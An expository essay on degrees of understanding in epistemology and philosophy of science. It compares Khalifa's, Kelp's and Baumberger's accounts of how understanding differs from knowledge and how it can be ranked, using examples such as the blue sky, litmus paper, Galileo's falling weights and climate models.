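# Degrees of understanding and how much explanation a purpose needs

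## Understanding, explanation and knowledge

People can understand the same thing to different degrees. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, the philosopher Khalifa compares Susan, an atmospheric physicist, with Bill, a student in her first-year class. Both may understand why the sky is blue, but Susan understands it better. Bill is not mistaken, but he may know only that blue light has a short wavelength and that molecules in the air scatter it in all directions. Susan also knows that the sun does not give off all frequencies in equal amounts, that the upper atmosphere absorbs violet light, and that the workings of the human eye matter. She can relate these factors to one another, to deeper theory and to experiments.

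Philosophers who study degrees of understanding ask what the difference between Susan and Bill is, and how much of it matters for a given purpose. A driver needs to understand less about a car than a mechanic does, and an explanation that satisfies the driver may be useless to the mechanic. Most of the work comes from epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and the philosophy of science, and much of it is recent. The subject is difficult partly because the word "understand" covers several things.

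### Kinds of understanding

Grammar gives a rough first sorting of the types of understanding, which Baumberger (2011), in *Types of understanding*, illustrates with the climate. "You understand why the global mean temperature has increased" expresses explanatory understanding, or understanding-why, which is understanding why something is the case. "She understands global warming" expresses objectual understanding, which is understanding a subject matter or system as a whole. "You understand that the train leaves in an hour" expresses propositional understanding, which almost everyone in the debate treats as knowledge. People also often use "understand that" to hedge, so someone who says "I understand that you are angry with me" may be leaving room for correction. Khalifa sets aside some further uses, such as understanding German or understanding how to play the trumpet.

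Baumberger distinguishes understanding-why from objectual understanding by how much a person has to take in, rather than by grammar, because the same state often fits two grammatical forms. Understanding why temperatures have risen means understanding the causes of global warming, and "the causes of global warming" is a noun phrase. A single explanation of a single phenomenon is enough for understanding-why, while objectual understanding requires a theory or some other large body of information. Someone who understands global warming can say why temperatures have risen, and also what effects the rise will have, how it is linked to deforestation and the burning of fossil fuels, how far it is likely to go, and how the changes will vary over the globe.

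Khalifa thinks explanatory understanding, or understanding why, already captures whatever is philosophically important in objectual understanding. Baumberger disagrees, arguing that a person could have all the separate explanations and still not see how they fit together and support each other. This is a limited problem for Khalifa, who counts the relations between explanations among the things that a good understander grasps. Baumberger's other argument, which he takes from Victor Gijsbers, is harder for him to accommodate. Eighteenth-century biologists who only classified animals, with no interest in explaining them, could predict whether a newly found species would be warm- or cold-blooded. They seem to have understood something about the animal kingdom without understanding why any animal was as it was. Khalifa's side would presumably have to call this well-ordered knowledge rather than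 understanding, which is possible but a little strained.

### What an explanation adds to a description

The standard vocabulary for explanations comes from Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). The explanandum is what needs explaining (strictly, for them, the sentence that describes the phenomenon). The explanans is the set of statements that explain it.

Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then climbs fast. That describes what happened but doesn't explain why. The explanation is that heat reaches the glass tube first and the glass expands, which gives the mercury more room, so its level falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does, and the level rises. The explanans contains two sorts of statements: particular conditions (there is a glass tube, partly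 full of mercury, in hot water) and general laws (how far glass and mercury expand with heat, how poorly glass conducts it). Together they logically imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

So anyone who had the explanans beforehand could have predicted the drop. Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction. Many everyday explanations fail this test, such as "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed", since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

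Critics found the demand for laws too strict. Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, quotes a case of Michael Scriven's in which a man reaches for a dictionary, catches the table with his knee, and tips a bottle of ink onto the carpet. He can explain the stain completely, and so could a caveman who knew no physics. Hempel answered that the explanation tacitly assumes laws that connect the stain with the open bottle and the jolt. Khalifa doesn't require a law, only that the explanans make a difference to the explanandum, which usually means that if the explanans had been different, the explanandum would have been too. If blue light's wavelength had been longer, for example, the sky would have been a different colour. This weaker requirement fits the ink bottle case better. It also keeps what was right in the older one, because an explanation must still tell us at least part of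 what the sky would look like if something changed, which even a detailed description of the sky leaves open.

De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009), in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, distinguish explanation from understanding by the number of things each relates. Explanation can relate just a theory and a phenomenon, while understanding always also involves a person who understands. A textbook can contain a correct explanation of why the sky is blue even if nobody reads it, and two students who do read it can understand it to very different degrees.

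### Knowing facts and seeing connections

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook. The student knows a lot but may understand very little. It is much harder to imagine someone who understands a lot but knows very little.

Knowledge can come in isolated pieces. A person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding seems to need connections, even when its object is small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a spilled cup of coffee, which we make sense of by relating the spill to the knee that jostled the table. Baumberger makes the same point about the climate. Someone who knows that greenhouse gas concentrations and the global mean temperature have both risen,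 but does not know that the gases are the main cause of the warming, lacks an understanding of global warming.

The obvious remedy is to give her the missing fact. A climate scientist whom she has good reason to trust tells her that temperatures have gone up mainly because of greenhouse gases. She now knows why they have gone up. Baumberger denies that she understands why, so long as she has no idea how these gases could warm anything and has only the scientist's word for it. What she lacks, in the usual term, is a grasp of the explanation: she can repeat it, but she cannot use it to answer further questions. Baumberger, who adapts a proposal by Alison Hills, spells this out as a set of abilities. A person who understands can, to some extent,

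- follow and give an explanation that shows how temperature depends on the gases;
- conclude, from the information that the gases have increased, that temperatures have probably increased;
- do the same for similar cases that did not happen, and say, for instance, what a smaller increase in the gases would have led to.

Baumberger thinks she could not gain this understanding by collecting more facts, even facts about how temperature would respond to various concentrations, because she might know all of them and still be unable to apply them to a new situation.

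Other philosophers think that this requirement is too strict. Someone chopping onions understands why her eyes are watering, even if she knows nothing about the mechanism. Stephen Grimm objects that if understanding required knowing the mechanism, most of our everyday understanding would not qualify. Testimony also seems to be enough in some cases. If you ask a colleague why he is late and he answers "traffic", you understand at once. But this answer works because you already know how traffic delays people. A teacher explaining Type II diabetes cannot count on students having similar background knowledge, and some of them will leave able to recite the lesson without understanding it.

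Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, states the puzzle behind these cases. If understanding is a systematic knowledge of causes, and a speaker can pass on knowledge by simply telling, why can a speaker not pass on understanding in the same way? For whole subject matters, the claim that a speaker cannot is fairly easy to accept, and *Social Epistemology and the Acquisition of Understanding* defends it for objectual understanding in particular. No single sentence does for diabetes what "traffic" does for lateness. For understanding-why the dispute looks partly like one about where the scale begins. Those who trust testimony can say that the person who has only heard about greenhouse gases understands the warming a little. Baumberger says that she has not reached even the minimum. Nobody claims that she understands it as well as the scientist does. (Some philosophers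 argue from the existence of such degrees that understanding cannot be knowledge at all.)

Luck also separates understanding from knowledge. Suppose a reader picks up, by chance, the one reliable book about global warming on a shelf of plausible but mistaken ones. On a widespread view, she does not know what the book has taught her, because she could so easily have believed something false. Baumberger holds that she still understands global warming, because she can explain it and give reasons. Jonathan Kvanvig goes further and holds that a reader could come to understand history from a book full of errors if her dyslexia miraculously turned its contents into truths. Grimm, Duncan Pritchard and Khalifa all deny that understanding can come from that much luck, although Pritchard accepts it in cases like the bookshelf. Experiments on how people judge such cases have given mixed results. Luck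 probably matters less to how well someone understands than to whether she knows, because the lucky reader at the shelf would do as well in an examination as one who had found the same book in a good library.

### The thing understood and the vehicle

If understanding is a matter of seeing connections, there are two views of what those connections link. On one view, they link pieces of information. *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge* (Grimm 2006) describes Linda Zagzebski's version, on which a person who understands sees how pieces of information fit together, so the connections seem to lie inside that person's mind. The rival view places the connections in the world. When we understand why a metal bar rusts, we grasp how the rust depends on the moisture and the metal, and this dependence holds whatever anyone believes about it.

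John Greco separates the object of understanding, which is the thing a person understands, from its vehicle, which is the representation through which she understands it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a map of Midtown Manhattan. A visitor who studies the map comes to understand how the streets and landmarks are laid out, so the city is the object and the map is the vehicle. Similarly, a driver looks at the fuel gauge to learn about the fuel. If the visitor instead asked what the map's colours and typefaces stand for, the map itself would be the object. Given this distinction, one can say that people use the connections among their beliefs and theories to understand connections in the world.

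Understanding a theory (the vehicle) does not guarantee understanding the phenomenon it is about (the object). Baumberger's example is phlogiston theory, an abandoned chemical theory on which burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. A historian can understand the theory thoroughly enough to say what it implies, answer questions about it, and explain why chemists once found it attractive. But she cannot use it to understand combustion, because phlogiston does not exist. To understand the world through a theory, a person must commit herself to it and the theory must be at least broadly right, but neither condition is necessary for understanding the theory itself.

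Physicists have also disagreed about what a vehicle must be like. De Regt and colleagues recall that Lord Kelvin's test for understanding a subject in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of it. Quantum theory ended its use as a general test. Erwin Schrödinger then complained that nobody could visualise Werner Heisenberg's version of the theory, matrix mechanics, and held that we cannot understand anything we cannot grasp in space and time. Heisenberg replied in effect that a theory nobody can picture may still let us understand quantum phenomena. The vehicle need not be a theory. Zagzebski (2001), in *Recovering Understanding*, stresses diagrams and visualisation, and a person may learn how a machine works by handling it and moving its parts. But scientists usually need a theory or model, and then they have to understand both the model and whatever it is a model of. They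 may understand one much better than the other.

### Distrust and return

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers of science avoided the topic of understanding because they saw it as a feeling. Hempel and Oppenheim distinguished the feeling of familiarity from theoretical understanding, which for them meant showing that a phenomenon is a special case of a general regularity. They had good reasons to distrust the feeling. A falling stone is more familiar than the law of gravitation that explains it. And after a long bombing of a town, empathy makes it just as easy to "understand" that morale collapsed as that it hardened into defiance. De Regt and colleagues read Hempel as excluding understanding from the philosophy of science altogether. Hu shows that this is too simple by citing passages in which Hempel writes that scientific explanation seeks a systematic understanding of phenomena.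 These passages make clear that Hempel rejected only familiarity. Hu also proposes that Hempel could measure explanations by what they would do for ideal scientists. This is a reconstruction, and Hu admits that Hempel never set it out.

Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that having a psychological side does not make understanding merely subjective, since knowledge also has one in that it involves belief. Interest in understanding revived more widely towards the end of the century and just after. Catherine Elgin argued that much of what people achieve in science and art aims at understanding more than at knowledge. Zagzebski thought it one-sided to study intellectual virtues only in relation to knowledge, and Kvanvig argued that understanding has a distinctive value which knowledge lacks. In one respect this was a return to an older idea. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, notes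 that several scholars of Greek philosophy think *episteme*, the word behind "epistemology", is better translated as "understanding" than as "knowledge". In the philosophy of science, Henk de Regt insisted that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and psychologists have since studied the gap between the two experimentally. De Regt and Dieks (2005), in *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, then offered a criterion for when a theory is intelligible, which depends on context, so a theory that fails it at one time may meet it at another.

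## Scales that run from the least understanding to the most

We say that people understand things more or less, better or worse, superficially or in depth, as Hubert and Malfatti point out in *Towards Ideal Understanding* (2023). We also use the verb without any degree, as in "You simply don't understand" or "Now I finally understand". Philosophers call this outright understanding. The two uses are related much as height is to being tall. People's heights vary continuously, but in a given conversation some people are tall and others are not.

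Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, observes that everyone in the debate accepts that understanding has degrees, but that most theories are still about outright understanding. Such theories address whether someone understands something, not how well. Several philosophers have since tried to provide a scale. Interest in degrees came partly from an argument that they distinguish understanding from knowledge.

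### The argument from degrees

Carter, Gordon and Grodniewicz, in *Understanding a Communicated Thought*, imagine two people reading that Grigory Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in the mathematics of shapes. One is Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, and the other is a fourteen-year-old with no particular interest in mathematics. Both can come to know that Perelman proved the conjecture, and it would be odd to say that Tao knows it more. But Tao understands what he has read far better. The argument from degrees starts from contrasts of this kind:

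1. Understanding a subject matter comes in degrees. If someone understands geometry, we can always ask how well.
2. Knowing that something is true does not come in degrees. One passenger may have better evidence than another that the train leaves at noon, but if both know it, neither knows it more.
3. If understanding a subject were just knowing truths about it, it would amount to knowing one long conjunction of those truths, and knowledge of a conjunction has no degrees either.
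4. So understanding a subject is not just knowing truths about it.

Kvanvig, Pritchard, Zagzebski, Wayne Riggs and Grimm have defended versions of this. Carter and colleagues add that the argument applies mainly to objectual understanding and less obviously to understanding-why, although Susan and Bill seem to differ in degree there too.

Hetherington (2005), in *Knowing (How It Is) That P*, denies the second premise. Its defenders usually say that knowledge is a threshold: once a true belief has enough justification to be knowledge, more justification improves the person's position without improving her knowledge. Hetherington replies that this only describes what knowledge is like if the premise is true, and gives no reason to believe it. His own argument starts from his knowledge that he has two hands. He also knows, to some extent, how it is that he has them, and a surgeon knows this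 much more fully, because she knows about the tendons and veins. Knowing that something is so and knowing at least minimally how it is so always go together, he argues, since the bare fact is itself one aspect of how things are. He concludes that they are the same knowledge, and that the surgeon therefore has better knowledge that she has two hands. (In a book of 2001 he had tied the quality of a piece of knowledge to the strength of its justification instead.)

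The last step is doubtful. Someone is a parent if and only if she has at least one child, and parents have different numbers of children, but a mother of five is not more of a parent than a mother of one. It seems more natural to say that the surgeon knows more truths about her hands than to say that she knows this one truth better.

A simpler reply is to grant that each piece of knowledge is all-or-nothing but reject the third premise. In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp (2015) holds that how well a person understands a phenomenon depends on how much she knows about it and how well she has connected what she knows. A student who knows sixty out of a hundred truths about the French Revolution does not know the conjunction of all hundred, but she knows more of it than a student who knows ten. Something can therefore come in degrees even if none of its parts do. This seems right, and it means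 that the existence of degrees of understanding is not enough to show that understanding is something other than knowledge. An opponent would also have to show that no amount of knowledge is enough for understanding.

### Three ways to build a scale

Baumberger distinguishes three ways to explain degrees of understanding. A philosopher can say what the least understanding is and then how a person can improve on it. She can describe the best possible understanding and measure how far people fall short of it. Or she can say directly what it is to understand something to a certain degree, without defining either end of the scale.

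Daniel Wilkenfeld and Dellsén both define degrees of understanding directly. For Wilkenfeld, how well someone understands a phenomenon depends on how accurately she represents it and what kinds of good inferences she can make about it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén says that someone who understands a phenomenon grasps a model of what it depends on and what depends on it. The more comprehensive and accurate the model is, the better she understands the phenomenon.

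Baumberger cites Grimm as an example of someone who starts from a minimum. In *Understanding and Transparency* (2015), Grimm argues that infants and animals can understand things they cannot put into words. Susan Carey and her colleagues showed babies of seven to ten months a beanbag flying out from behind a screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, the babies looked noticeably longer if nobody was there than if they saw a person. They seem to have inferred that someone had thrown the bag. In Alison Gopnik's laboratory, children of two or three could work out whether the shape, colour or size of a block made a machine play music. Rats can apparently tell a cause from a mere correlation, and New Caledonian crows grew wary when a stick moved with no human there to move it. Grimm thinks that understanding consists in grasping what depends on what, which the child or animal seems to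 have done in each of these cases.

Some philosophers hold that a person who really understands something must be able to say why it is so. Grimm grants that they can distinguish "animal" understanding, in which a person only grasps dependencies, from "reflective" understanding, in which the person can also articulate the reason. Baumberger treats this distinction as a two-level theory of degrees, with animal understanding as the minimum and reflective understanding as an improvement on it. He raises a dilemma for any theory of this kind.

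If the conditions for minimal understanding leave out some of the respects in which understanding can improve, they are a poor basis for explaining the improvement, and it is unclear why good understanding is not simply understanding plus something else. Grimm's two grades risk this problem, because someone who can articulate dependencies has an extra ability, not just a more reliable grasp of more dependencies. If the conditions cover every respect and a person has to meet all of them in every setting, the minimum is too demanding, and the babies and crows certainly fail. If she can miss some of them in some settings and still understand, the theory no longer builds on a minimum and instead explains degrees directly.

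The dilemma is a good one, but Grimm himself can probably escape it. He mentions the two grades only as something an opponent might say, and he denies that understanding requires articulacy. So he could hold that understanding improves as a person grasps more dependencies more reliably, and that being able to talk about them is a separate accomplishment. But then a mechanic who cannot explain anything he does might understand engines as well as one who can, which not everyone will accept.

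Kelp objects to starting at the bottom of the scale for a different reason, and calls it one of the fundamental errors in the literature. He thinks philosophers who begin by looking for a threshold tend to set it too high and end up denying understanding to people who plainly have some.

### Khalifa: more explanations, better tested

In his 2017 book, Khalifa starts with a definition of minimal understanding and two principles for comparing people's understanding. He derives the rest of the scale from these, including an ideal at the top.

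Khalifa sets a low minimum for understanding. Someone has minimal understanding of why p if, for some q, she believes that q explains why p, and it is at least approximately true that q does. Bill easily meets this condition. So does the woman who has only a climate scientist's word that greenhouse gases caused the warming, although Baumberger denied that she has any understanding of why temperatures have risen. Khalifa does require her to have the concept of an explanation, and he thinks that anyone who has it can answer some questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Henk de Regt and Anna Höhl, in a review of Khalifa's book, find this too optimistic. A student may believe her professor's explanation of an electric circuit and have no idea what would happen if a resistor replaced one of the LEDs. They also find the minimum itself quite weak. But this does little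 harm to a theory of degrees, because the professor understands the circuit better than the student whether we place the student just above the bottom of the scale or just below it.

The first comparative principle, the Nexus Principle, is that, other things being equal, whoever grasps the explanatory nexus of a fact more completely understands the fact better. The nexus is the set of all correct explanations of the fact, together with the relations between them. Two people can know the same explanations and still differ in understanding, because one may realise that A explains C only by way of B, or that a deeper cause lies behind both A and B, while the other has just a list. Some of these relations concern which explanations are better than others. Oxygen helps to explain every fire, but it is rarely the best explanation, since oxygen is usually present when nothing is burning.

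Khalifa holds that a person's grasp is more complete the more explanations and relations she grasps, the more important these are, and the more detail she has about them. He does not want to turn this into a number. He says that in most real comparisons, two inquirers share some explanatory information and one of them has more.

Khalifa's second principle, the Scientific Knowledge Principle, is that, other things being equal, one person also understands better than another if her grasp of the nexus more closely resembles scientific knowledge. A person has scientific knowledge of an explanation if, because of scientific evaluation, her belief in it could not easily have been false. In this evaluation, she considers plausible alternative explanations, compares them using the best methods and evidence, and forms her beliefs accordingly. So a physicist who has tested an explanation against its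 rivals understands better than a colleague who only read it somewhere, even if both could write down the same explanation.

A case from particle physics illustrates the two principles separately. The physicist Bjorken proposed scaling laws that explained how particles scatter in certain collisions. Khalifa argues that the laws did not yet give physicists the understanding they wanted, because the explanation was incomplete without the underlying microphysics and had too little experimental evidence behind it. Richard Feynman then supplied the microphysics with his parton model (physicists later identified partons with quarks), and this made the grasp of the nexus more complete. Physicists then compared Feynman's model with its competitors and found it better, which brought their grasp closer to scientific knowledge.

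Both principles hold only when other things are equal, and often they are not. One person may have a more accurate explanation while another has a better grasp of the evidence for theirs. Khalifa accepts that there may then be no clear answer to who understands better, unless the context settles which difference matters more. The problem does not arise with Susan and Bill, because Susan is ahead in every respect. Petri Ylikoski, in his review of Khalifa's book, thinks this leaves too much open. He argues that Khalifa's theory cannot deal with trade-offs between different ways in which an explanation can be good, because Khalifa says little about what an explanation is and even less about how explanations relate to each other.

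Khalifa then uses the comparisons to define the top of the scale. Someone ideally understands why p if and only if it is logically impossible, and not just beyond human powers, for anyone to understand it better. Very roughly, this means having maximally scientific knowledge of the complete nexus. Hubert and Malfatti say they do not know what "maximally" scientific knowledge would be. It is also unclear whether anyone could reach the top, even in principle. If it were always possible to add more detail to an explanation, then for every possible understander there would be a better one. That would not affect the comparisons lower down, but it would be awkward for Khalifa's account of outright understanding, which depends partly on how close a person comes to the ideal.

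### Kelp: distance from complete knowledge

Kelp starts with the highest degree of understanding. His theory concerns the understanding of phenomena, a term he uses broadly enough to cover Barack Obama, the Big Bang and the rise of the Roman Empire. Every phenomenon has what he calls a full account, the set of all truths that describe it and all truths about its place among other phenomena. For the Earth, this includes its size and composition, and also its movement around the sun. It seems natural at first to think that someone who knows the full account understands the phenomenon as well as anyone could.

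Kelp uses a piece of litmus paper to show that this is not quite right. Suppose a man knows four things: that a drop of some substance turned a piece of blue litmus paper red, that acids and only acids do this, that the substance was an acid, and that the paper turned red because it was. We would ordinarily say that he understands the event fairly well. Now add that he heard each of the four from a different person, in a different language, and that although he speaks all four languages he has not yet translated what he heard into one of them. His knowledge is the same as before, but he understands little or nothing of what happened to the paper. (The languages are there only to make the case vivid. All that matters is that he has not put the pieces together.)

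Telling him how the four facts are related may not help. If a fifth person tells him, in a fifth language, that the first two facts imply the third, he has one more isolated fact. Carter and colleagues use a similar regress as a separate argument against reducing understanding to knowledge. They say that however many truths about geometry a pupil learns from a trusted teacher, it remains an open question whether he understands geometry.

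Kelp answers that the person's beliefs must themselves be connected, and that beliefs about the connections are not enough. The man should base his belief that the substance is an acid on his beliefs that it turned the paper red and that only acids do this. A person's knowledge is maximally well-connected when her beliefs rest on one another in a way that matches what she knows about which truths explain or support which. Kelp defines maximal understanding of a phenomenon as fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge of it. He defines degrees of understanding by distance from such knowledge, so the closer a person comes to it, the better she understands.

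Hubert and Malfatti find the same gap in ordinary physics. We can explain the fall of a cannonball by Newton's law of gravitation or by the conservation of energy, and someone may know both explanations without realising that they are related. Hubert and Malfatti accept Kelp's general framework but require more connection than he does. They think a person's knowledge of a phenomenon should also fit with her background beliefs, such as those about other scientific theories, because otherwise she will suffer from a kind of dissonance.

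"Distance" suggests a measurement, and Kelp does not have one. In *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding* (2017), Kelp admits that he has done very little to fill in the details. He rejects a simple count of known propositions, because understanding can be broad or deep and two people may approach the maximum by different routes. He does give a rule for the easy cases. One person, A, understands a phenomenon P better than another, B, if three conditions hold:

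- everything B believes about P, A believes too: β(B, P) ⊆ β(A, P);
- the knowledge that contributes to B's understanding of P is part of A's, and A has more: κ(B, P) ⊂ κ(A, P);
- every connection within B's knowledge of P is also present in A's: γ(B, P) ⊆ γ(A, P).

By this rule, someone who knows and has connected all four facts about the litmus paper understands the event better than someone who knows only the first two. The rule does not rank a person who knows only the first two against one who knows only the first and third, since each knows a fact the other doesn't. Kelp and Khalifa can both rank two people when one is ahead in some way and behind in none, but neither can say much about other pairs.

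Kelp's rule also has consequences for people whose beliefs are right by luck. He imagines a biologist who has carefully studied a phenomenon and knows a good deal about it, though not everything. The founder of a sect makes up data and a theory about the same phenomenon to suit his own interests, and comes to believe them. By coincidence, his beliefs match the biologist's exactly. On roughly Kvanvig's view, degrees of understanding depend only on how coherent and informative someone's beliefs are, so the founder would understand the phenomenon as well as the biologist does. By Kelp's rule he understands it less well, because much of what he believes is not knowledge.

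Most people will probably agree with Kelp about the sect leader. But the sect leader could presumably pass an examination as well as the biologist, and so could the lucky reader at the bookshelf. It would be strange to mark the reader down as heavily as the sect leader. Kelp offers the best reason to treat them differently: inventions have no connection with the phenomenon, so they give the inventor little or no cognitive access to it. The reader has such a connection because somebody did the research for her book.

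### Galileo's weights, a student and a passive being

Peter Lipton argued that a person can understand why something is so without having an explanation of it, and one of his examples is Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. Suppose that heavier bodies fall faster. Tie a light weight to a heavy one. The light weight should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy weight alone. But the pair is also heavier than the heavy weight alone, so it should fall faster. Nothing can do both, so how fast a body falls must be independent of its mass. Lipton thinks that anyone who follows this understands why the acceleration has to be independent of mass. But it is not an explanation, he says, because it only derives a contradiction from the opposite assumption and does not say directly why mass makes no difference. (A direct explanation is that gravity pulls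 harder on a heavier body in exact proportion to the body's greater resistance to being accelerated.)

This is a problem for anyone who identifies understanding with having an explanation. In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding* (2013), Khalifa conceded that people like Galileo have some understanding, but argued that explanation is still the ideal by which to measure it. He claimed that for every way of understanding something without an explanation, there is a correct and reasonably good explanation that would provide the same understanding and more. Another of Lipton's examples illustrates this. A boxer, Baker, has agreed to lose on purpose in the tenth round, but his opponent Able knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. Someone who knows only about the fix understands to some extent why Able won, since Able would have won anyway, but someone who also knows about the punch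 understands it better. Similarly, Khalifa said, a person who knows what does determine acceleration, and can therefore also rule out mass, understands falling bodies better than Galileo did.

Kelp attacked this view in 2015. His main counterexample is a student who learns about falling bodies in three stages. First, a teacher tells her the correct explanation, which we may suppose is the best and most complete one there is. Later she hears a rival explanation, Aristotle's, which sounds just as plausible, and she has no way of choosing between them. Finally, she learns about Galileo's tied weights and can dismiss Aristotle's explanation. She now understands falling bodies better than she did at the start, even though she already knew the best explanation then. So knowing the best explanation cannot be the ideal.

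Khalifa had tried to block this kind of case in advance. He argued that nobody knows an explanation unless she can rule out its rivals, because otherwise she has only made a lucky guess, like a doctor who cannot exclude other causes of a patient's symptoms. Kelp replies that this is false of knowledge we get from other people. The student knew the explanation because a reliable teacher told her, though she could not have ruled out any rivals. Kelp seems to have the stronger argument, at least if we can learn explanations from testimony at all. His own view handles the case easily. The full account of the phenomenon includes the facts that a rival exists and that it cannot be true, so the student moves closer to the maximum by learning them.

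The counterexample does not apply to Khalifa's book, however, because the ideal there is scientific knowledge of an explanation, rather than just knowledge of one. A student who has considered a rival explanation and found out why it fails has come closer to scientific knowledge, so by the Scientific Knowledge Principle she understands better than before. In effect, ruling out rivals is a separate way to move up the scale in the book, whereas in the 2013 paper it could count only as part of knowing the explanation.

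Khalifa's treatment of Lipton also changed. In the paper, someone who has followed only Galileo's reasoning about the tied weights is low on the scale. In the book, she falls below the minimum, which requires believing a correct explanation. Khalifa introduces "proto-understanding" for people who seem to understand without an explanation. They do not yet properly understand, but they have some grasp of the explanatory role of a piece of information. This keeps his definitions tidy, but it also illustrates Kelp's warning, since it ranks a person who has followed Galileo's reasoning below one who has merely accepted an explanation from her teacher. Kelp sets no minimum and can say that the person who followed the reasoning has some understanding.

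Kelp's third test case is a being who knows everything but cannot infer or predict anything. It knows which conclusions follow from which premises, but has no need to draw those conclusions because it already knows them. Kelp finds it plausible that this being understands everything. If so, Wilkenfeld and others are wrong to hold that understanding requires an ability to draw inferences or manipulate representations. On Kelp's account, the being has maximal understanding of every phenomenon as long as its knowledge is also well-connected, which he assumes.

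A person who believes that a substance is an acid because of how litmus paper behaved has normally inferred the one from the other, so it is unclear how the beliefs of a being that cannot infer anything could rest on one another. Kelp could say that the being's beliefs have always rested on one another without any inference, but he would need to explain how this differs from merely knowing that one supports the other, which the litmus case showed to be insufficient. Khalifa's book also has some difficulty with the being. It grasps every explanatory nexus completely but has never compared an explanation with its rivals, so on one reading of the Scientific Knowledge Principle, a scientist who had somehow tested her way to complete knowledge would understand things better than the being does.

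Someone can also agree with Kelp about the passive omniscient being and still hold that everyone else needs the ability to draw inferences. People have to apply what they know to new situations, which was Baumberger's reason for denying that more facts are enough, but an omniscient being faces no new situations.

### Whether there is a single maximum

Baumberger thinks that measuring from a maximum is more promising than building on a minimum, because it avoids his dilemma. But he doubts that there is a maximum of the required kind. The claim that maximal understanding does not depend on context could mean that it is independent of any context at all, and he is not sure this makes sense. It could also mean that the maximum is always of the same type, such as knowing the best explanation, but then one exception is enough to refute it. Kvanvig has argued that we can understand some phenomena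 that have no explanation. If he is right, the best understanding of these phenomena cannot consist in knowing their best explanation. Baumberger finds it more plausible that maximal understanding of a phenomenon is simply the best understanding it allows than that such phenomena cannot be understood maximally.

This objection is aimed at Khalifa. Baumberger concedes that complete and well-connected knowledge is a more promising candidate for the maximum, since a person can know truths even about a phenomenon that has no explanation. He still prefers to define degrees directly, by the respects in which understanding can vary, which avoids assuming a fixed maximum.

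Hubert and Malfatti defend starting from an ideal of understanding. How well someone has to understand something depends on whether she is a child or a Nobel prize winner, and on what she is trying to do. Describing the ideal lets a philosopher set these differences aside at first. They also worry that someone who looks only at improvements within a particular context may overlook ways to improve understanding all things considered. Their ideal is not omniscience, because omniscience would always require scientists to know more without specifying what.

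An ideal may well be useful as a guide to what to look for, but it seems less important for comparing how well people understand something. Kelp's rule for when one person understands better than another, the most precise thing he says about degrees, does not refer to the maximum, and neither do Khalifa's two principles. We can tell that Susan understands why the sky is blue better than Bill does without knowing what perfect understanding of it would be, or whether anyone could have it.

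## The respects in which understanding can be better or worse

Most comparisons are less one-sided than the one between Susan and Bill. One person may have the better theory of something, while another is better at using the theory she has. To compare them, we need to know the respects in which understanding can be better or worse. Kelp offers two, which are how much a person knows and how well connected her knowledge is. Baumberger offers three and adds a condition that a person must meet, though exceeding it does not improve her understanding.

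His definition is for objectual understanding. Nobody understands a subject through a theory without being sufficiently committed to that theory. Given the commitment, the quality of a person's understanding depends on

- her grasp of the theory,
- how well the theory answers to the facts, and
- how good her justification is for committing herself to it.

"Theory" here includes models, diagrams and works of history. Baumberger offers what philosophers call an explication, which replaces an everyday concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be close enough to the old one that we are still talking about understanding, and more useful for describing what science achieves. He does not claim that it captures everything people mean by "understand".

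### A climate scientist and her model

Baumberger's main example is a scientist who understands climate change through a large computer model. Some of the model's equations come from physical laws, such as those for moving fluids. Others rest on empirical assumptions, for instance about how much sunlight clouds reflect.

First, the model has to be accurate. It can leave out a great deal as long as it represents the processes that significantly affect the climate. Clouds form on a smaller scale than the model can resolve, so modellers use a simplified formula for their overall effect. Some models are more accurate than others. Global circulation models represent the atmosphere, oceans, sea ice and land, but mostly take greenhouse gas concentrations as given. The newer Earth system models add the carbon and sulphur cycles, so they can also represent how a changing climate affects those concentrations.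 Other things being equal, someone who uses an Earth system model understands climate change better.

Baumberger thinks this holds even if the predictions get worse. A more faithful treatment of clouds can make a model fit the data less well overall, for example if the model has the humidity wrong. As long as the model still performs reasonably, he says, the scientist's understanding has improved, because the model is now more like the climate. But he also says that the new model can explain feedbacks involving clouds, which the old one could not. So someone who thinks only usefulness matters could agree that understanding has improved, but for this second reason.

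The scientist also has to grasp the model well enough to answer questions with it. How would temperatures develop if greenhouse gas concentrations stabilised? How much of the warming of the last fifty years is due to human activity? Nobody can solve the equations with pencil and paper, so she must be able to run the model on a computer and interpret the results. Baumberger compares two scientists who can both do this with the same model. One of them has experimented with models for years and can say roughly how the results would change if some component were different. The other can hardly ever tell without running the model again. The first scientist understands climate change better, although they have the same model and the same reasons for trusting it. (Most novices who are nearly as good as their teachers at calculating exact answers apparently fail at qualitative problems of this sort.)

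How well a scientist understands also depends on her reasons for accepting a model. The model should fit the available data, agree with other models that differ from it in their details, and have support from physical theory. Suppose two scientists use the same model equally well, but one can check for herself that it is good, while the other mostly has to take her colleagues' word for it. Or suppose only one of them can rule out a mistaken rival model. In both cases Baumberger thinks the better justified scientist understands better. For the same reason, he holds that luck lowers the degree of understanding even where it does not destroy it.

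Justification seems to me the least secure of the three. A scientist who can check the model herself probably also knows where it is likely to fail, and Baumberger counts judging a theory's limits as part of grasping it well. If we hold grasp fixed, so that the two scientists would give the same answers to every question about the climate, it is less obvious that one understands the climate better. Baumberger himself doubts whether more data supporting a model always improves understanding.

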